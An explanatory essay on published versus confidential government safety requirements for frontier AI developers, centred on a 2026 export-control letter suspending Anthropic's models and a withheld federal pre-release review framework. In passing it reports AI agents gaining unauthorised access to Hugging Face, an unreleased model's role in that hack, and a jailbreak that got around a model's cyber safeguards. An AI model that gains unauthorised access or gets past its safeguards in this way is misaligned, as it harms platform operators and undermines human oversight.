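# Published or Confidential: How Safety Requirements on AI Developers Are Issued, and What Secrecy Does to Predictability

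## Four ways to issue a safety requirement

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Few companies do this, because training such a model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months on one computation, known as a training run. When the run ends, the developer tests the model and decides when to release it and to whom.

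Until recently developers made those decisions almost entirely on their own. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, gives the usual argument for changing that: a model that could help cure a disease could also help someone build a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack, and each company still judges for itself which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Events in 2026 made the cyber risk more concrete. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that in June President Trump ordered a scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, apparently in reaction to their cybersecurity risks. A month later a large number of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own through software tools) gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing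 open-source AI. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, links breaches of this kind to growing enforcement pressure from federal agencies.

A safety requirement, broadly defined, is anything a government demands of an AI developer to reduce danger from a model, whether the demand is legally binding or backed only by pressure. This broad definition is useful because many American demands have had no AI statute behind them. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes a mix of company-specific interventions, voluntary frameworks and executive actions that shapes the industry outside formal rulemaking, with few published standards.

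### Four separate choices

A government makes four independent choices when it issues a safety requirement. It can write a general rule for everyone who meets a stated description, or an individual order for one named company. It can publish the text or issue a confidential requirement, whose text it withholds from the public, though the companies bound by it may have read it. It can make a standing requirement, or an emergency order that takes effect at once, without the usual consultation, because officials judge delay dangerous. And it can bind the company in law or ask for cooperation that is voluntary in name. People who argue about safety requirements often contrast "a published rule" with "a secret emergency order", which are only two of the sixteen possible combinations.

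What each party can know about a safety requirement depends mostly on whom it addresses and whether it is public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is general and public. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that the way California implements it will matter well beyond the state, and readers can check that claim against the statute. The review framework that officials wrote under Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, is also general, but the White House has withheld the text from the public. Also in June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on that company alone.

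A published order to a single AI developer is harder to find. The nearest case is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments that six named companies signed on 29 September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates that the administration and the companies later added, including 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor. The accord is an imperfect example because the six companies made the same promises together and no official ordered them to do anything.

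| | Public | Confidential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General rule | California's SB 53 | The pre-release review framework under Executive Order 14409 |
| Addressed to named companies | The White House Accord and its dated commitments (six companies) | The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic |

The examples also differ on the other choices. SB 53 is legally binding, while the review framework is not, at least officially. The letter to Anthropic took effect immediately, while the Accord gave its signatories months to act.

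Confidential requirements also differ in how many people can read them. The recipient of an individual order can read it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials briefed a handful of technology firms on the review framework and told them that the text would stay private. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that had read it were the big ones and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. So a general rule could cover a smaller developer that knows only what the press has reported about its contents.

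This is one reason to think a confidential general rule is harder to defend than a confidential individual order, even though the individual order looks more sinister. In *Secret Law* (2018), a study of American national security practice, the legal scholar Jonathan Manes illustrates this with search warrants. People generally accept a judge sealing a particular warrant, but almost everybody would object if the law of searches were secret. A sealed warrant is tolerable because published law says when a judge may grant one. The No-Fly List, which bars people from US airspace, had no such public standard, because the government kept secret the criteria for adding or removing people. The comparison therefore supports a confidential individual order only when public law governs its use. If an official improvises the standard along with the order, the order is closer to the No-Fly List.

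Manes would grade each case on five scales: how much the secret law affects the public, how novel and unforeseeable it is, how much detail the government discloses, how long the secrecy will last, and how deep it is. Depth depends on whether outsiders know the secret exists. The review framework is a shallow secret because its existence is public.

Requirements can also move from one cell of the table to another. Codification turns requirements that a government first imposed by orders or practice into standing published law. It is not automatic, since an informal process can become permanent without anyone writing it down in public. The AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, fears this will happen to the federal review of frontier models. Codification can also produce a patchwork, which is a set of requirements on the same subject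 that differ in scope, definitions or duties because different bodies wrote them separately.

### Six parts of a requirement

Even a single requirement can be partly public, because it has six parts and a government can publish or withhold each one separately.

- The trigger is the fact or measurement that brings a model or company under the requirement, such as the amount of computing used in training.
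- The duty is what the company must then do: hand over the model for examination, delay a release, install a control, file a report.
- The test is the procedure for checking the model or the company, for instance a battery of hacking exercises with a pass mark.
- The reason is the danger, or the intelligence about a danger, that moved the government to act.
- The finding is the result for one particular model.
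- The penalty is whatever follows a failure. It may be a fine or a refused licence, and under a nominally voluntary scheme it may be nothing more definite than official displeasure.

Export controls have long treated these parts differently. De Mooy recounts that American rules made the trigger public by publishing technical thresholds (key lengths for encryption, performance figures for computing hardware), so that a company could work out its own obligations. The test stayed secret because the government's methods of assessment were classified. With the No-Fly List, by contrast, everyone knew the consequence but nobody outside government knew the trigger.

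The executive order publicly describes the core duty of the federal review framework, which is to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the standards officials apply are not public, and that neither the administration nor the companies have to release a finding or say whether a company took part. The Accord's duties and dates are public, but it has no formal penalty. Baker Botts notes that Trump called it "morally binding".

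Sometimes the test is also part of the trigger. Under Executive Order 14409, a model counts as a covered frontier model, and so comes within the framework, because of how it performs on a classified test of cyber capability. If officials withhold that test, they also withhold much of the trigger. With encryption, officials could keep the methods secret without much harm to exporters, who could still look up the key length separately.

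A secret requirement also differs from confidential information that a developer gives a regulator, although the phrase "secret AI review" can suggest either. Tax law is public even though tax returns are private. Similarly, a government could publish a review procedure in full while keeping confidential a company's unreleased model, its source code or an unrepaired security flaw. The legal scholar Dakota Rudesill, writing in Just Security, defines secret law as legal authorities that require compliance and are classified or otherwise unpublished. A company's trade secrets impose no requirements, so they fall outside this definition.

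The finding is hard to place on either side of this border, because officials write it but base it on the company's own information. De Mooy would classify specific technical findings and disclose the existence, length and outcome of a review. Rudesill's definition also excludes demands that carry no legal force, so an unpublished voluntary framework might not be secret law. That difference may matter less to a company deciding whether to cooperate than to a lawyer. In De Mooy's reading of the federal process's first eight weeks, the government applied pressure and the developers probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

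### Predictability

Predictability is how well a developer can tell, before it acts, what the government will require of it and what will happen if it doesn't comply. A flat ban is perfectly predictable, so predictability does not depend on leniency. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1944 that fixed rules announced beforehand let people "foresee with fair certainty how the authority will use its coercive powers" and plan accordingly (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, 2016).

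A developer commits chips, electricity and staff to a training run before it knows exactly what the model will be able to do. De Mooy's standard is that the developer should be able to predict, before the run ends, whether its model will face review. A published computing threshold easily meets that standard. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and several American proposals use 10²⁶. A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second in total. It would cross the European threshold after about 29 days and the American one after about 289. A developer planning a 60-day run on this cluster would therefore know at the start that its model will exceed only the European threshold, a small example of the patchwork created by differing rules.

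A developer cannot do such a calculation for a classified test of the finished model's capabilities. It can extrapolate from its earlier models, or run its own hacking exercises and hope that they resemble the government's.

A computing threshold is more predictable, but it is not necessarily the better trigger. De Mooy concedes that computing power is a rough proxy for danger. A company can plan a training run to stop just short of the threshold. More efficient algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, and further training after the main run can change what a model does while using far less computation than the threshold. A capability test comes closer to measuring what officials worry about. She suggests using a public screen to tell developers whether to expect a review, and keeping the detailed benchmarks behind it classified.

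A developer setting a launch date also needs to know when a review period starts, who can extend it, and whether silence at the end means permission. In late July 2026, with the federal framework reportedly near completion, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described weeks of uncertainty and listed more basic questions: what the review process was, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. The developer's customers face some of the same uncertainty, because a hospital or bank that has built a service on one company's model has to plan around the government's decisions about that company.

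### Fuller on making law public

The best-known argument that rules must reach the people they bind comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Rex decides every case ad hoc, legislates retroactively, or announces one thing while his officials do another. His rules are unintelligible, contradict one another, demand the impossible, or change too often for anyone to follow. He also fails, as *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) paraphrases it, to publicise his rules "or at least to make available to the affected party" what he expects of them.

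That "or at least" matters for confidential requirements, because an order that the company has read meets the minimum, however little the public knows. A general framework that officials have shown to only some of the developers it describes does not meet the minimum for the others.

Fuller reasoned that nobody can have a moral duty to obey a rule that the ruler keeps secret from him, and that a system that fails completely to publish its rules, or to meet any of his other seven principles, is not law. *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024), a set of Pomona College course notes, objects to his first premise, that real laws exist only where subjects are morally obliged to obey them, arguing that immoral laws are still laws. The notes add that a villain instructing his henchmen would also need to follow Fuller's advice, which makes the eight principles look more like rules for effective command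 than a morality.

The objection does not change the practical point that a developer cannot use a rule it has not seen to guide its decisions. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, laws both guide citizens and direct officials in dealing with citizens who disobey. A secret rule fails to guide citizens but may still work perfectly well for officials. An agency can classify models as dangerous or safe by a standard that no developer has read. But it cannot give developers fair notice of the basis on which they will have to answer for their models, and on the Encyclopedia's account such notice is part of the reason for requiring laws to be public.

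Celano's *Publicity and the Rule of Law* holds that a law is public when it is common knowledge, which takes more than each person knowing it separately. If officials gave every developer the same confidential document, each would know its own duties, but none could be sure that its rivals had received identical terms.

Fuller himself allowed that some tasks of government call for what he termed managerial direction rather than general published rules, and responding to a fast-moving danger from a single model may be one of them. The philosopher Joseph Raz accepted such particular orders on the condition that open and relatively stable general rules guide how they are made.

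A published rule may still tell a developer very little, which is why Fuller lists clarity separately from publication. CNA reports that, under the Accord's published timetable, the companies are to announce by the end of 2026 a process for controls that monitor models "around critical areas" and keep them from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". This wording doesn't specify which areas are critical or who decides what is unexpected. Baker Botts notes that some commentators have questioned how clear and how strict the controls are. A private letter telling one company exactly which model it could not export, and to whom, would leave the public uninformed but give that company a firmer basis for planning than the Accord does.

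## A confidential emergency order to one developer

US export law lets the Commerce Department regulate a single company by letter. The Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Most of its rules are public, but BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a non-public notice that a particular export now needs a licence, even if the published rules do not require one.

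### How an "is informed" letter works

The power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is published on GovInfo, the federal government's publications site. Commerce's duties under the Act include telling people that they need a licence, "either individually by specific notice" or by amending a regulation, and keeping the public "appropriately apprised" of changes in policy. A later section allows interim controls on emerging technologies, such as informing one person of a licence requirement.

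The Export Administration Regulations set out the grounds for a letter. The relevant ground in June 2026 appears in BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. BIS may notify a company individually if it finds an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up serving military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Anyone can read this ground, so the letters have more basis in public law than the No-Fly List had, but the evidence officials rely on in a particular case stays private.

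BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, a neighbouring provision about ordinary military use, allows only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration to give individual notice or direct someone else to do so. If an official gives notice orally, a signed written version must follow within two working days. Section 744.22 contains neither rule and names no signatory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June letter himself, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

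A letter binds at once. Lawfare explains that BIS uses letters to avoid the delay of notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers public responses before finalising it. In its guidance to exporters, BIS (2024) says each letter specifies which items or activities need a licence, the policy for reviewing applications, and how to apply. A company that goes ahead without a licence faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as any other violator. Applying may not help much, because BIS reviews applications under § 744.22 with a presumption of denial, so a letter requiring a licence is close to an order to stop.

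Neither § 744.22 nor the 2024 guidance forbids the recipient to talk about the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government keeps its letters private. A recipient can apparently still announce that it has received one, at least if the letter contains nothing classified. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), the trade lawyer Nancy Fischer reported that some recipients had already complained the letters were unfair, particularly because BIS didn't always send similar ones to their competitors.

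### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards meant to stop people from using the model's hacking abilities.

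Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers to look for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. These groups together spent thousands of hours on the search. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

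Amazon researchers then reported a way around one of Fable's safeguards. According to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, in the newsletter keepingpacenews, Amazon warned senior officials on Thursday evening. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time the next day, 12 June.

The letter's wording is known through a leak to Bloomberg. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes the main demand. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic therefore could not give the models to its own foreign employees without a licence, even if they worked in the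 United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

The order did not prohibit American users from using either model. But Anthropic could not reliably verify a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer and left its other models running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

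Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, while some reports gave the company about 90 minutes to comply. The cut-off came later than either account suggests. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), whose post is also titled *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 pm Eastern time, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. If the letter bound Anthropic on receipt, and if using a model counts as an export, Anthropic may have been making unlicensed exports to its foreign customers all evening. An order that takes effect immediately is hard to obey literally when it requires switching off a service with a very large number of users.

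It's also unclear how much warning Anthropic had. An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes a secret letter "issued without warning". However, Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the letter, it was an escalation after a refusal, and Anthropic had some warning.

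### Restoring access

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, and the two sides kept talking for the next two weeks. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a model's conversations and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9%, a higher figure than the one in Anthropic's own post.) But the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

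The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". If that is correct, the government's own testers thought well even of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the letter. Those safeguards could still have had a serious flaw, but the testers' view makes the lack of an explanation for the order more noticeable.

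Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his decision that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to entities named in an annex. This spared Anthropic from applying for a licence under a presumption of denial. Bove counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies in the annex. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, adds that the permission extended to those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

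Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide from 1 July, 19 days after they lost access. Mythos 5 remained available only to a limited set of American organisations while talks about other partners continued. Sources count the interruption from 12 June to 30 June as either 18 or 19 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives 19, apparently by counting both the first day and the last.

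When the controls ended, Anthropic announced several commitments to the government. It would give designated agencies early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and assign staff to help with testing. It would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It didn't say whether Commerce had demanded any of them in exchange for lifting the order.

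### What stayed unpublished

| | What the government published | What outsiders learned anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text of the order | Nothing | Anthropic described its scope the same evening, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June |
| Legal basis | Nothing when it issued the order | The leaked letter cites the Act's section on emerging technologies and § 744.22(b) |
| Technical concern | General remarks by officials, with no test results | Anthropic described the Amazon report and its own tests |
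| Conditions for lifting the order | A post by Lutnick saying that officials had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5" | Anthropic listed its changes and commitments, but not which of them were conditions |

Lutnick's word "approve" is striking, because no published federal rule made the release of a model depend on the Commerce Department's approval.

Even Anthropic couldn't see the whole requirement. The letter stated what it had to stop doing and the penalties, but Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence by that evening. Anthropic could plan for the next day, but it had no published standard for working out when it could sell Fable again.

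Members of Congress had similar trouble. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), a letter of 18 June, four members of the House asked Lutnick twelve questions. They asked him to confirm which law he had used and to say what facts supported the finding of a risk of military-intelligence use. They also asked who could restore access and by what criteria. Several questions concerned other developers: whether models still on sale had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested all of them against one standard, and whether anyone else had received a letter. The members offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting, so they were not asking Commerce to publish anything that would help an attacker.

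### The case for acting fast, and the objections

The administration blamed Anthropic for the order. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. S&P Global reports that the head of BIS, Under Secretary Kessler, told members of Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job.

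Anthropic disputes how serious the problem is. It says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same findings. If so, the shutdown removed very little danger, since those models stayed on sale. Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence the government relied on. CyberScoop leans towards Anthropic's account, finding it odd that the decision concerned capabilities that were by all accounts not cutting-edge.

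Still, officials had to decide before anyone had finished those tests. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if people could easily get around Fable's safeguards, the risks could be large enough to prompt government intervention in any other technology. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless describes the conservative approach as stopping the export first and deciding the technical merits later. Commerce could restore access if it turned out to be wrong, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a power grid or a bank.

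This is a good argument for a fast order but a weaker one for keeping the order in place for 18 days without a public explanation, particularly as the shutdown also harmed security. Axios reports that losing the models had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. The shutdown also locked out some defenders who would have used Mythos to find and repair flaws.

The order was also a poor fit for the reported danger. Export law is about foreign recipients, but a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. Anthropic shut down access for everyone only because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws about the transfer of sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model. Lawyers disagree about whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports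 anything, and a court could read the law more narrowly than Lutnick did.

Critics objected most to the choice of one company. Just Security found no clear reason why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models, and noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic said it had the most capable hacking model in the world, so a neutral standard could easily have applied to it first. But because Commerce published no standard, it couldn't show that it had applied a neutral one. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by issuing public guidance on the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and how likely other models were to face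 the same treatment.

Anthropic did not object to the government having this kind of power. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes a post that Amodei published in June, before the order, in which he said the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment showed that it presented unacceptable risks. He wanted the power limited to four kinds of danger, including cybersecurity, and asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The June order concerned one of those dangers and began with a third party's finding, so the disagreement was mostly about process. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, found it troubling for the rule of law that so few facts were known. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the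 risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were flawed and overly complex, but at least predictable.

### What other developers could infer

A rival that wanted to avoid a similar order had to guess what triggered this one from the few facts available. Commerce might act on any reported jailbreak of a powerful model. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it warned that such a standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Or officials might act only when a jailbroken model also has exceptional hacking ability, which would concern only the few developers near the frontier. Or they might have acted mainly because Amodei reportedly refused to withdraw Fable when asked, in which case rivals should take informal requests very seriously. Each explanation calls for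 different precautions, and the facts known in June did not rule any of them out.

A developer could be more confident that testing a model with the government before release gave no protection. Anthropic had done that in the weeks before launch and still lost both models three days after it.

OpenAI also limited its next release at the government's request. On 26 June, the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for listed customers, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. The government later cleared the model for broad release.

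The restriction on OpenAI suggests that officials wanted any model with strong cyber abilities to go to selected customers first, whoever made it, which weakens the theory that hostility towards Anthropic explains everything. But OpenAI held back a model that its customers did not yet have, while Anthropic had to take one away from people already using it. Another developer could reasonably conclude that accepting a limited release in advance was better than risking a recall. The developer still couldn't tell how capable a model had to be before officials would ask, how long the limited phase would last, or whether refusing would bring an "is informed" letter.

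More developers were likely to face these questions soon. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, the lawyer Katherine Forrest (2026) expected others to match the Mythos models soon and said nobody knew what would happen then. She also pointed out that action after release won't always work, particularly with open-source models. Anthropic could obey Lutnick's letter because it controlled access to the computers that ran Fable. A developer that lets people download its model can stop offering new copies, but it can't switch off the ones already on other people's machines. It could comply with an order like this one only if the government contacted it before release.

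## A confidential framework for the leading developers

Ten days before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, President Trump ordered officials to design a regular process for examining powerful models before release. His order, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), but the framework that officials then wrote is not public. The order is therefore the best evidence of what a developer has to deal with, although it leaves most of the practical rules to the framework.

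### The text of the order

Most of the order concerns the defence of computer networks. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, better protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI.

Section 3 deals with frontier models. Trump gave the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to build a test and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and Homeland Security through CISA, which helps defend civilian networks.

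A model becomes a covered frontier model when it reaches a threshold in a "classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting several other officials, but the wording does not make clear what the director determines. Grammatically, "such a determination" refers to setting the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean deciding whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. The director probably does both. Officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and Hickok thinks even some of a model's developers may not learn the result if they lack security clearance. The law firm Latham & Watkins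 warns companies building models with significant cyber abilities that they will probably have to ask the government whether a model is covered.

A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Earlier drafts reportedly set the limit at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Trump had postponed signing one draft because he did not want anything "to get in the way of that lead" over China, CBS News reported.

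The order counts the 30-day limit back from the date when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", though news reports usually describe it as 30 days before public release. These partners are organisations that get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The model goes first to the government, then to the partners, and later to the public. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so a developer can't work out a public launch date from the text.

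The developer and the government choose the partners together, but Mondaq points out that the order contains no criteria for doing so. An earlier section gives some idea of who Trump had in mind. It instructs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Guidance on this was due within 30 days, a month before officials had to define "covered frontier model".

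The government's access is subject to "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These terms seem mainly to protect the developer, since officials would be handling an unreleased model that a rival or a foreign spy would want. But Trump left the details to the framework, and a nondisclosure term could also restrict what a company says about its own review.

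The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The general provisions preserve agencies' existing legal powers and state that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so if officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order.

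### GPT-5.6 as a test case

The review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best documented, although it took place before officials had finished the framework. Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, so the case is a reasonable guide to how the process works. The account below draws mostly on *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

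| Step | What happened | Rule that remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding out whether the model is covered | OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before launch | The threshold, and whether officials ever designated GPT-5.6 as covered |
| Government access | OpenAI and the government worked closely together before the broad launch | When the period starts, what officials test and whether they can extend it |
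| Release to trusted partners | On 26 June OpenAI released the model to a small group, at the government's request | Who qualifies as a partner and who has the final say |
| Release to the public | The administration gave OpenAI the green light on 8 July, and the broad launch followed on 9 July | What a model must show to get approval, and what happens if a developer launches without it |

The order provides for access and for choosing partners, but not for officials to clear a public launch, so the approval on 8 July has no basis in it. OpenAI had wanted to skip the limited phase. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's request "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

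Officials' role in choosing the partners is also uncertain. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation, while Semafor described them as partners the government had approved. Only Semafor's account suggests that officials could reject a partner. De Mooy notes that the criteria for choosing these organisations remain unpublished.

GPT-5.6 was in limited release for 13 days. If the government had a later model for the full 30 days and partners then had it for another 13, its developer would wait 43 days between handing it over and selling it to the public. But 13 days is a single observation, and the developer has no rule for predicting whether the next limited release will last five days or fifty.

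### Finished on time and withheld

In late July, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and sent back edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework "was complete by the deadline". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

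Officials met companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when the framework came up. Both could be true, because officials held more than one meeting. The reports leave unclear what the companies read. Semafor's sources said before the meeting that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not yet seen the details, by which they may have meant the final version. Forlini describes the document discussed as a current draft and could not establish whether it was final.

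By that evening, three sources had told Axios that the White House did not plan to release the text. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that only participating companies would get the details and that the order does not require publication.

Trump ordered a classified benchmark but did not designate the framework itself as classified, and policymakers had expected to see it, so classification doesn't explain the decision to withhold it. The closest to an official reason is a remark to Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean officials were "going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark suggests that at least part of the framework is unclassified, but it explains little, since it only asserts that officials may withhold the text. Forlini could not tell whether they were worried about national security, wanted to avoid input from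 outside experts, or had some other motive.

One reason to keep the benchmark secret, according to Hickok, is that adversaries could use it to work out which attacks the government can detect. The start date of a review period would be less obviously useful to them.

### What the press has reported

Nolan gives the fullest account of the framework's contents. It reportedly covers closed-source models (those the developer keeps on its own computers and sells access to) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Her source said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined.

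This description doesn't fit the order well. The order covers a model based on its cyber abilities, whether or not it is closed-source. Perhaps the classified benchmark supplies the missing definitions. Or officials may have written a framework with a different scope, since "national-security risk" could easily include biological weapons. The difference matters to a developer whose model is good at biology but mediocre at hacking, because it could determine whether the framework covers that model.

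Companies are reportedly expected to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than versions from the middle of training. This makes the review more relevant to what customers will use, but a bad result will come when changes are most expensive. Various administration officials will run the review, rather than one agency.

During the 30 days, submitted models are to stay in high-security environments that log access in detail, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan thinks this probably means the company's own employees. If so, a developer could lose much of the use of its newest model for a month. She points out that earlier governance proposals often overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models, and that an unreleased model was involved in the hacking of Hugging Face. But the order's insider-risk terms apply to the government's access, so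 "employees" might mean government employees, in which case the developer could keep using its model as before.

### The dispute over "voluntary"

In the administration's view, a developer that releases a model without review has broken no rule. The administration bases this on the text of the order. Section 3 lists things that developers "would be able to" do and sets no penalty for those that do none of them. The disclaimer rules out reading the section as a licensing scheme. According to Nolan, the companies at the August meeting also agreed to the arrangement.

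The Center for American Progress calls the scheme voluntary in name only. It argues that Trump has taken control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. It cites the order against Anthropic, which came ten days after Trump disavowed licensing, and OpenAI's wait for approval. It concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps amount to one.

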